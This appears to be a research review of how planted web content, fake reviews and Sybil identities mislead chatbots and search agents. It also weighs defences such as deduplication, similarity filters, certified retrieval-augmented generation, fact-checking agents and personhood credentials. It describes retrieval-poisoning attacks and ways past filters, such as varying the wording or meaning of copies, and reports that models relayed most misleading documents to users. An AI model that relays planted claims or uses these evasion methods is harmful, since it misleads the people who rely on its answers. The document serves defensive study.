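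This answers the most alarming predictions but leaves some doubts. The largest language model in the experiment had 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard mathematical assumptions, but it also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

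Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from a catastrophic loss of performance to the disappearance of rare data. They conclude that the catastrophic versions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the threat to rare data is real. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

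Neither side of this debate is about disinformation. Collapse makes rare content rarer, whereas someone who plants a claim wants it to become common. A false claim that appears on only a few pages might even be among the first things a collapsing model loses. Keeping the original data, the remedy for collapse, preserves the data's variety, but it also preserves the owner's twenty reviews if they are in that data, so the model can still recommend the wrong restaurant even if its writing remains as diverse as ever.

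The two problems could combine when only a handful of pages contradict a popular falsehood, because a loss of diversity might remove those pages. No experiment described here has tested this.

### Readers, volunteers and publishers

Citations should let readers check an answer, but few people follow them. Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to click through to a source when Google shows no AI summary. By December 2025, 24% of people used AI search tools every week. These figures do not measure how many readers believe a false answer because it has a footnote.

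Even a reader who clicks on a citation may not reach the original source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot may cite any page that cites the original. If it cites one of the well-known news sites that linked to Pravda, the reader sees a trusted name and would have to follow a second link to find the network. AI systems can also attach a trusted name to their own mistakes. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained that they had put false headlines under the BBC's name.

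Volunteers do much of the work of breaking the chain, and there is very little evidence about how they are coping. The supplement forum moderators' account of spam to the Cornell researchers is anecdotal. The Wikipedia count allows a rough estimate of the workload. If an editor needed five minutes to check each of the 1,907 links and find a better source, the job would take about 160 hours, spread over 44 languages. That is manageable once, but it becomes harder if software can add links faster than people can remove them. Nobody has measured whether that is happening.

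The supply of reliable text is also under pressure. In a study of robots.txt files, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to ask AI crawlers to stay away. The misinformation sites mostly had no rules for these crawlers, though people sometimes describe this as propagandists inviting them in.

The gap also narrows when sites actually block crawlers instead of relying on robots.txt, which is only a request. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested which sites refused to serve a page to a visitor that identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites did. For a second crawler name, Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. The shortage of reliable text therefore depends partly on crawlers obeying robots.txt, and those that ignore it will still get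 much of that text.

Publishers block crawlers partly because they receive little in return. Şimşek cites a forecast that visits from search engines to publishers will fall by more than 40% within three years, and notes that licensing deals with AI companies go mainly to large publishers. Sadeddine and colleagues describe how sites could lose readers, advertising and donations, publish less, and leave AI systems with poorer material. That is an extrapolation, but if a local newspaper closed, it would leave the kind of data void that planted text fills most easily.

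### Following one claim over time

No known study has followed a single planted claim from a hidden publisher through a chatbot to new web pages and back into a model. The long-term studies look at material in aggregate and don't trace individual claims. Visokay and colleagues cover more than seven years of web pages, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cover 20 months of crawler rules.

The idea that repetition gradually makes a claim normal to AI systems is still a hypothesis. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) discusses campaigns in which real people post AI-written messages supplied by a central organiser, and argues that a long campaign could produce enough of this text to bias later models. Its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put poisoned text directly into training data, not from a campaign that has biased a model.

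Old errors on Wikipedia come closest to showing a complete loop. *LaunderBench* (2026) documents ten cases in which an unsourced statement appeared in an article and other sites then repeated it. One such statement was that the children's book character Amelia Bedelia had an origin in Cameroon. Archived versions establish that the Wikipedia statements came first. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its own error. One original statement carried a "citation needed" warning, which the sites that repeated it left out. These records show unsourced claims acquiring sources, but they do not include the step through a chatbot.

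*LaunderBench* also tested how models judge such claims. When the models saw only the repeated versions, GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of the ten claims and Claude Opus accepted one. When they also saw a page about where the claim came from, GPT-4o-mini accepted one and Opus accepted none. A third test replaced that page with the original unsourced Wikipedia text. Opus still accepted none, but GPT-4o-mini again accepted seven, treating the origin of the error as another source that agreed.

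## Filtering planted text and checking claims

Most defences against planted text examine the text itself. A filter can compare a page with other pages, score how well it is written, or check whether its claims are true. The first two methods take little compute, and developers already use them on training data, but they can miss false text that is well written and not copied. Checking claims has worked well in tests, though mainly when a researcher gave the model the right evidence.

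### Duplicates and badly written pages

Deduplication can fail to remove a claim that someone posts many times. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication filter to their simulation of planted comments, the same number survived. The filter compared whole documents, so it would miss a comment pasted under a hundred different articles.

Finer methods compare smaller pieces of text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared the training data for an open 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed repeated lines, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. It then split each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marked the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences had appeared before. A document counted as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs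 were duplicates.

This could catch a single review that the restaurant owner had pasted under dozens of articles, but not twenty reviews that were each worded differently. It is also hard to apply to the largest datasets. Tilde's English data were too large for the program, so the developers relied on whatever deduplication the original datasets had undergone.

Quality filters can also miss planted text. Tilde dropped documents with fewer than 50 words, too many digits or capitals, or too little punctuation. An article copied from a Russian state news agency would normally pass all these tests. Dolma 3 uses a trained classifier and sets a different passing score for each subject, but a short planted comment barely changes a page's score. Raising the passing score would remove more honest pages along with the planted ones.

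### Comments and page snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, three changes that would deal with comments more directly. The simplest is to treat comments separately when extracting text from a page. A developer could delete them all, or filter them separately so that a 37-word comment couldn't pass just because the article around it was well written. Deleting them all would lose more on forums and question-and-answer sites, where the public's posts are the main content.

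A developer could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Graf and colleagues' counts suggest that this would affect fewer than 1% of crawled pages, so the developer would lose little. However, an attacker with enough accounts could switch to sites that require them.

Their third proposal is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and flag the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Honest readers also add comments between crawls, so this is a weak signal by itself. The comparison also needs an earlier snapshot, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive were new. Comparing snapshots might be more useful for finding comments that have disappeared by the next crawl. A moderator may have removed them, and a developer could then remove the older copies too.

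Site owners can filter comments before crawlers collect them, for example with software that flags repetitive posts. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so better spam detection in WordPress would protect most of them.

### Removing Russian propaganda from TildeOpen

Tilde's developers went beyond general quality filters and tried to remove propaganda. They began with blacklists of web addresses, including sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts for spreading propaganda. They still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine in what was left, as one would expect if state media stories spread to sites that no regulator has listed.

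They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method selects documents by subject, regardless of which side they take. An article by an exiled Russian journalist about the shelling of Kharkiv uses much the same vocabulary as a Kremlin account of it, so the filter would probably remove both. It might also remove a school history of the Second World War or advice for gay teenagers. The developers' description of the filter includes no estimate of how much legitimate writing was lost.

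It is also unclear whether the model ends up better protected on those subjects. In the experiments on trained models, planted text seemed to have most influence where little other text contradicted it. If some propaganda escaped the filter, perhaps because it was in an article about football, there would be less Russian text to contradict it than before. The model would still learn about the war from its other 33 languages, which may compensate. But the clustering step applied only to Russian, and the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages, so the blacklists would have to catch its translations.

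A similar filter would be much more damaging for a small language. Tilde had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so the deleted documents contained about four billion tokens if they were of average length. That is more than all the Macedonian text in the collection (3.6 billion tokens) and about eight times the Maltese (0.5 billion). Blocking state media can be just as damaging, and would remove nearly a fifth of the pages in the Uyghur part of FineWeb-2.

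Leaving the text in is also riskier for languages with little training data. Tilde repeated text in these languages up to 2.5 times during training so that the model would learn them better, which also repeated any planted pages that had passed the filters.

### Finding copies among search results

An agent that searches the web has far less text to filter, perhaps ten passages at a time, so it can compare them all. Lee and Kim tested two ways of doing so on groups of six planted passages, some near-identical and others with varied wording.

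The simpler filter measures the overlap in words between two passages, A and B:

J(A, B) = (distinct words in both) / (distinct words in either).

"Best tacos in Austin" and "Austin has great tacos" share two of their six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.60, the filter caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the groups with varied wording.

The other filter compares meaning. The E5 model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter flags passages whose lists are closer to each other than a chosen threshold. To measure false alarms, Lee and Kim also ran it on pairs of honest passages about the same topic.

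| Filter | Threshold | Groups of copies caught | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Meaning | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Meaning | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Meaning | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

In the last two columns, the detection rate is a share of groups but the false-alarm rate is a share of pairs, so the middle threshold may be a worse compromise than it looks. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If all ten were honest and about the same topic, a filter that flags 1.8% of pairs would flag an average of 0.8 pairs per search, and one that flags 12.1% would flag more than five.

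Two honest reviewers who liked the same dish will write passages with similar meanings, and the filter cannot distinguish these from passages written by one owner with two accounts. An agent that deleted everything flagged would lose real agreement, which is often its best evidence. It could instead keep one passage from each flagged group, but Shao and colleagues found that counting agreeing reports only once makes a capable model's answers worse when the reports are independent.

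The attackers in this test also were not trying to beat the filter. Lee and Kim's passages had to differ in wording but did not have to differ in meaning. An attacker who knew about the filter could have each fake customer praise a different dish.

### Blocking forums and looking for anomalies

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell tested defences at three points in an agent's work: the choice of sources, the retrieved text, and the finished report.

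The researchers first blocked the eight large sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. This necessarily stops the attack, because all the altered pages were on those sites. They then ran all 176 questions with and without the block. Co-STORM did not search more to make up for the lost pages, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

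Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but they measured only a tiny loss. A language model graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score was 4.30 out of 5 without the block and 4.26 with it. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that these scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and would not show the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a well-written report on cancelling a broadband contract can omit the one trick that customers have found to work. How much blocking harms reports is therefore still largely unmeasured, and it may be worthwhile for many questions.

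A fixed list of sites also does not cover small forums, comment sections on news sites, or ordinary websites that someone has hacked.

A less drastic defence is to have a language model read each search result and judge whether it looks manipulated. The researchers estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not report how well the checks would work. A small specialised classifier would need less computation, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train one on, and it would lag behind new marketing techniques. It could also filter out honest posts that recommend a brand.

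Some earlier attacks on retrieval used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish and have high perplexity, so a filter can remove them. To test whether planted text can be detected statistically, the researchers used three detectors to score 300 genuine snippets and 300 with planted text. The planted ones were slightly more fluent, so a filter for strange text would have removed text from real Reddit users and kept the advertiser's.

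Reversing the filter to remove the most fluent text would not help much. Given a random pair of snippets, one planted and one genuine, the best of the three detectors would identify the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reversed filter would also penalise people who write well.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports by comparing each report that named an invented product with a clean report on the same question. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these pairs averaged 0.857 for Co-STORM, while pairs of clean reports on different questions within the same topic averaged 0.723. The other two agents showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a manipulated report looks at least as plausible as a clean one.

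This comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than two on different questions. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Even so, a defender would rarely have a clean report to compare with, and one added sentence changes a long report very little. A more promising clue is that the invented restaurant appears in only one source. None of these tests covered that clue, and a rule against names found in only one source would also exclude a real restaurant that had just opened.

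### Answering from each passage separately

Some defences try to limit the harm from each planted passage that gets through. A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one passage can affect how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead divided the passages into groups, had the model answer from each group alone, and combined the results. One version combines keywords from the answers, and another combines the model's predictions as it writes.

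Unlike an ordinary filter, the method comes with a proof. For some of their test questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a minimum answer quality against any attacker who plants no more than a set number of passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The proof does not depend on recognising planted text, so fluent writing does not weaken it.

A simple vote is enough to see where such a guarantee runs out. Suppose an agent answers from each of ten passages and picks the most common answer. If *m* passages are planted and *c* honest ones lead to the correct answer, the correct answer wins only when

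c > m.

Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages and chooses the answer that the most passages give. It answers correctly if five passages give the right answer and three are planted, but it will always answer wrongly if six are planted with the same wrong answer, because at most four can give the right one. An attacker often needs to plant fewer than half, since many honest passages are on the right subject but do not answer the question.

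In Lee and Kim's benchmark, when planted passages had to compete for places, they took about four of the top ten on average, so five of the other six would have to support the correct answer to outvote them. In about a tenth of the searches, no supporting passage reached the top ten. In their forced test, with six planted passages against two correct ones, the correct answer could not have won a fair vote.

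*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a later method of this kind, which repeatedly draws three passages from the eight retrieved and combines the results. In its experiments, 20% of the retrieved passages were planted by default, rounded down, which makes one in eight. This is an easier test than a Sybil attack, which could plant several. With one planted passage, 62.5% of the possible sets of three contain no planted text. That falls to 35.7% with two planted passages and 17.9% with three. A set that contains one planted passage will not necessarily produce a wrong result, so the method may tolerate more planted passages than these figures suggest.

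Answering separately from each group of passages has drawbacks even without an attack. The model has to run once per group. It may also fail on a question that needs two passages together, such as one that gives a restaurant's address and another that lists closed streets. Larger groups reduce this problem, but a single planted passage can then spoil the answer drawn from all the passages in its group.

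Schlichtkrull also points out that these methods stop an attacker from hiding what the honest passages contain, but that the model may still prefer the planted version. The methods all assume a limited number of hostile passages, but nothing in the text of the passages imposes that limit. Treating passages as votes therefore runs into the same problem Douceur described for identities.

### Agents that check facts

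In October 2025, Schlichtkrull proposed that agents check important claims before using them, much as a journalist would. An agent would first decide which claims are worth checking, because some are harmless or nearly certain. For each one, it would then search for other evidence, look into who is making the claim, decide whether to believe it, and explain that decision to the user.

To test whether this might work, Schlichtkrull reused the sixty invented scenarios in which nineteen models had to decide whether to pass a misleading document on to a user. Each model also saw versions of the scenarios that added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that the models passed on.

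| Model | No help | Refutation | Warning about source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 88.6% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The warning about the source worked better than the refutation for all nineteen models. Larger models were not reliably better at using either. After a refutation, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed on 3.3% of documents, while the version with 405 billion passed on 20%.

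These are large effects, but Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings, and the agents did not have to find them. The experiment measures whether a model follows a correct fact-check. It also contained no truthful documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. That matters because a warning can also make a model reject true claims, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the test by Metales and colleagues.

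Finding the evidence is the harder part. Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 result that the best automated fact-checking systems judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly, though newer models may do better. Because of this error rate, Schlichtkrull advises caution about letting agents make payments, even with fact-checking in place.

The evidence needed to check a claim sometimes does not exist yet. Without help, the nineteen models relayed 99.5% of the fake charity appeals, the worst result of any category. People give most generously just after a disaster, when a fraudulent appeal may be hours old and nobody has investigated it. Older false claims are easier to catch because misleading claims tend to recur, and human fact-checkers may already have checked them. Schlichtkrull suggests that agents consult a database of published fact-checks, which would take few resources and would not depend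 on the agent's own judgement.

Attackers can also plant text where the agent looks for confirmation. If an agent doubts one of the reviews the restaurant owner planted and searches for more opinions, it may find the other nineteen. A check is useful only if it uses a source the attacker does not control, such as a business register or a newspaper that sent someone to eat there.

Checking claims takes time and money. Typical fact-checking systems call a model once to write search queries and again to judge the results. The Cornell researchers estimated that screening every page would add up to 61% more model calls, and checking just one claim per page would add at least twice as many as that. This may be acceptable before an agent spends a user's savings, but not for every sentence in a low-stakes report. If an agent checks only some claims, an attacker could avoid the check by making a dangerous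 claim look trivial.

### Google's response and the German courts

Google says it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge from this statement how often planted text gets through. A case in Munich gives more detail on what happened when someone complained, though it involved an ordinary mix-up, not planted text.

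In January 2026, a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries found that Google's AI Overviews associated them with subscription traps and other scams. They said the system had confused them with unrelated firms. Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Google told a court that machine learning had revised the text and that the original was no longer available.

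On 28 May, the regional court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers wanted (LG München I, 2026). It barred Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and was responsible only after someone reported an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries are Google's own content, so the company is directly liable for them and cannot use the protections that EU law gives to hosts and search engines.

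PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasoning: AI Overviews use their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims with no legal remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability novel. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

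Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions. The courts considered different legal claims, so their decisions do not directly contradict each other, but they disagree about whose words a summary contains.

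A court in Aachen later granted an interim injunction over Google's AI Mode, which had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained the day he learned of the error, and Google replied that it would take no action (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*).

These rulings give companies a reason to correct false answers, but they would protect against planted text only in some cases. The Munich court's second ground would not apply if a summary faithfully repeated a lie from a planted page. Grünecker also reads the judgment to mean that a company, once notified, should check whether its sources support the summary, and a planted page would support it. Only those defamed by the falsehood could sue on this basis. That would include a restaurant that an AI summary wrongly accuses of poisoning its guests, but not a tourist who followed a recommendation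 for a bad restaurant.

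## Limiting fake identities

Filters and fact-checks examine a text's content, but the restaurant owner's twenty reviews mislead because one person wrote them all. A website can make each identity harder to obtain, look for identities that act together, or require proof that each belongs to a different person. Only the last approach relies on the trusted authority that Douceur showed is necessary to rule out fakes entirely. Even then, twenty different people may all be repeating what one person told them to say.

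### Making identities costly

Fake accounts are profitable when they earn more than they cost, and they seem to be cheap on Reddit. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller's price of two cents per upvote and estimates that about 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate comes from a small outlet and assumes that Reddit doesn't remove the votes.

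Ratings for AI agents can cost even less. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. An agent can look up others' ratings of an unfamiliar agent before hiring it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) could rate an agent without having used it. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base.

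One rating can be enough to change an agent's reputation completely, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need

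k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain would need only one.

On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the price of a rating. Xiong and colleagues recommend that influence cost more when more money depends on it. A reviewer might put down a deposit and forfeit it if they lost a dispute, or a rating might count for more if the reviewer had paid for more services. But a deposit discourages honest reviewers, who earn nothing from their reviews, while a fraudster can treat it as a business expense. And an attacker could give their ratings more weight by paying an agent they own, which returns most of the money to them.

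### Detecting accounts that act together

Investigators can also look for signs of a common operator by using an account graph, which maps links between accounts such as shared payments, devices or followers. On a blockchain, a new wallet can't pay fees until somebody sends it coins. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet, then the first payment into the sender's wallet, and so on. They then grouped reviewers whose money came from the same origin. This method flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC.

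Unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first coins from the same wallet, so shared funding does not prove a Sybil attack. The reviewers' behaviour is sometimes stronger evidence. In one group on Base, a single operator had funded 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then did nothing more. Fifty-six of the wallets even had the same number of earlier transactions.

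Timing and repetition can expose a group too. On BSC, 20 linked reviewers left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Xiong and colleagues measured how repetitive such a group is by its effective number of different scores,

D = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and p(x) is the share of ratings with score x. A group that used four scores equally often would have a D of 4. The BSC group had a D of 3.6 across its thousands of ratings, and gave a score of 70 almost three quarters of the time.

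On social media, investigators have long looked for duplicated posts, sudden bursts of activity, and accounts that have little history or rarely reply to anyone. According to Kunst and colleagues, language models can now give every participant in a campaign a different message in the style of their earlier posts. Searching for shared wording then reveals little. A campaign can also avoid bursts by spreading its posts over several days, although payments or devices may still link its accounts.

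Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured how much detection weakens when fake participants vary their contributions. They simulated hospitals that jointly train a model to predict patient deaths by sharing changes to the model instead of patients' records. A defence that gave less weight to suspiciously similar contributions stopped fake hospitals when their contributions were alike, but failed when the attacker varied them. Defences that limit the effect of outliers, for example by taking the median contribution, worked while the fakes were a minority. They failed when half the participants were fakes that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

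### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential proves that someone is a distinct human but not who they are. It builds on the verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that its holder can present to others. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, explain how a holder can use one to prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A personhood credential could work like this:

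1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not already received a credential.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. The signed secret is the credential.
3. When the person opens an account on a review site, the phone computes a code, c = H(s, site). H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse.
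4. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code came from a secret the issuer had signed but reveals nothing else about that secret.
5. The site checks the proof and looks for the code among its existing accounts. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the site refuses.

A site that allows three accounts per person could include a number from 1 to 3 in the hash function's inputs. Because sites have different names, they receive different codes for the same person and cannot compare codes to identify shared users. With one credential, the restaurant owner could post only one five-star review, which would raise the average from 2 to 2.5 instead of 4.4.

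Tertulino and colleagues tested a system that admits only participants with credentials, though they used hospital licences instead of anonymous proofs. The check rejected every fake hospital and kept the model as accurate as it was without an attack, even when 60% of applicants were fake. It added about 1% to the training time when the blockchain ran on a local machine. Hospitals are a favourable case because public authorities already license them and they don't need to be anonymous.

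### Privacy, exclusion, rented credentials and powerful issuers

Personhood credentials still leave some threats to privacy. The issuer has to keep a record of whom it has enrolled, which may include identity documents or biometric data. A thief who obtained someone's secret could compute that person's code for every site and find their accounts. Websites can also recognise people by their internet address or writing style. Supporters can reply that the usual alternative, showing an identity document to each website, discloses far more.

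Some people have no passport or smartphone, and others may refuse a face scan or fear any record that connects them to the internet. A website could accept several kinds of evidence, or make the credential optional and label the accounts that have one. An optional credential gives less protection, because an attacker can do without the label if an AI system gives unlabelled accounts equal weight. If the system ignores those accounts, it also ignores the people who could not enrol.

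People can also rent out their credentials. With twenty rented ones, the restaurant owner is back to twenty reviews and an average of 4.4. The credential still limits the attack, because the owner must find twenty willing people, each of whom gives up their own account on that site. Requiring a fingerprint to unlock the credential would make a stolen phone less useful, but would not stop people from lending their credentials. When someone loses their phone, the replacement credential contains a new secret and therefore produces new codes. Someone banned from a site could report a loss and start again unless the issuer limits replacements.

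The issuer may be the greatest weakness. A dishonest issuer could create any number of fake identities or refuse credentials to its critics, and someone who stole its signing key could also create fake identities. The guarantee that Tertulino and colleagues prove for their hospital system explicitly assumes an honest issuer and a secure key. Having several issuers would reduce the power of each, but a person who enrolled with three could open three accounts. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their lists, but that would further reduce privacy.

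### What Reddit and Meta check

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit announced human checks on 25 March 2026 for accounts that show signs of automation. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit was also considering World ID, a biometric service from a company run by Sam Altman. In November, Novaknown reported that Reddit still checked only suspected bots.

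These checks make automation harder but do not prove that each account belongs to a different person. Someone can unlock the same phone for several accounts, and an account that looks human never faces the check. A restaurant owner who types twenty reviews by hand might pass easily.

Reddit began putting an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, Dataconomy reports, but this figure doesn't measure how many fake accounts remain.

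Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants checks that are private and ideally need no identity document. AlternativeTo's *Reddit will start requiring "fishy accounts" to verify* reports that Huffman considers document checks the least private option but that Reddit may have to support them in places such as the UK and Australia.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has a policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In 2018 it defined this as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. That definition could cover real people in a secretly directed campaign. But Kunst and colleagues cite research showing that Meta later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves much coordination by ordinary users outside the policy.

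### Eighty-eight agents per owner on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast a person could register agents and couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script.

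The exposed database also contained every agent's login token, so an intruder could have posted from any agent's genuine account, including those of well-known agents. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of Wiz's warning.

The number of registrations also overstated activity. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 different agents in the forum's first 61 days, about 12% of the advertised total. It could not determine which of them acted without a person directing them.

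Moltbook had identity checks. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes how owners claimed their agents through an account on X. Agents also had to solve a puzzle before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that a person or a language model could get past it. A claim through X shows only that someone controls an X account. It does not limit how many agents that person runs, and an owner can give all of them the same opinions through their configuration files.

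Owning 88 agents is not in itself an attack, and the average does not show how many agents a typical owner had. But anyone who reads 88 agreeing posts on such a forum cannot assume that more than one person's agents wrote them. Meta bought Moltbook in March. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, a Meta executive praised it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". If the forum used that link to show which agents had the same owner, readers could count those agents as one source.

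### Valid agents with false reputations

The ERC-8004 registries provide clearer evidence of how far a valid identity can be trusted. They listed 173,473 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. These agents were the most likely to be real businesses, but Xiong and colleagues found flagged ratings on most of those that had been rated.

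| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Valid service agents with flagged ratings | 81.0% | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| Median score change for valid service agents after removal | −15.9 points | +7.1 points | 0.0 points |

The last row covers only agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, because the others had no score left once the flagged ratings were removed. On Ethereum, 205 of the 253 rated service agents had flagged ratings, and 144 of those also had unflagged ones. Removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score of these 144 agents by 15.9 points, which suggests that somebody had inflated the reputations of the agents that customers were most likely to hire.

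The other blockchains do not show this pattern. On BSC, scores rose when Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings. Someone may have been sabotaging competitors, but a program that gives nearly every agent a 70 could also have lowered the scores of agents rated above that. The researchers did not measure whether false ratings cost anyone money.

ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by sending coins to a new wallet and rating from there. A reviewer can attach proof of payment, but the registry does not verify it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof were flagged, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry check each payment and limit the influence of each person or funding group instead of each wallet.

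### Binding agents to their owners

Some proposals would tie every agent to a person who is responsible for it. In Lin and colleagues' BAID system, owners pass an identity check and then register their agents on a blockchain without publishing their personal details. An agent will work only after it confirms its owner's biometric data. When it interacts with another agent, it proves mathematically that it is running the registered program, so an attacker cannot replace the code without being detected. It must also prove that its owner has authorised the task.

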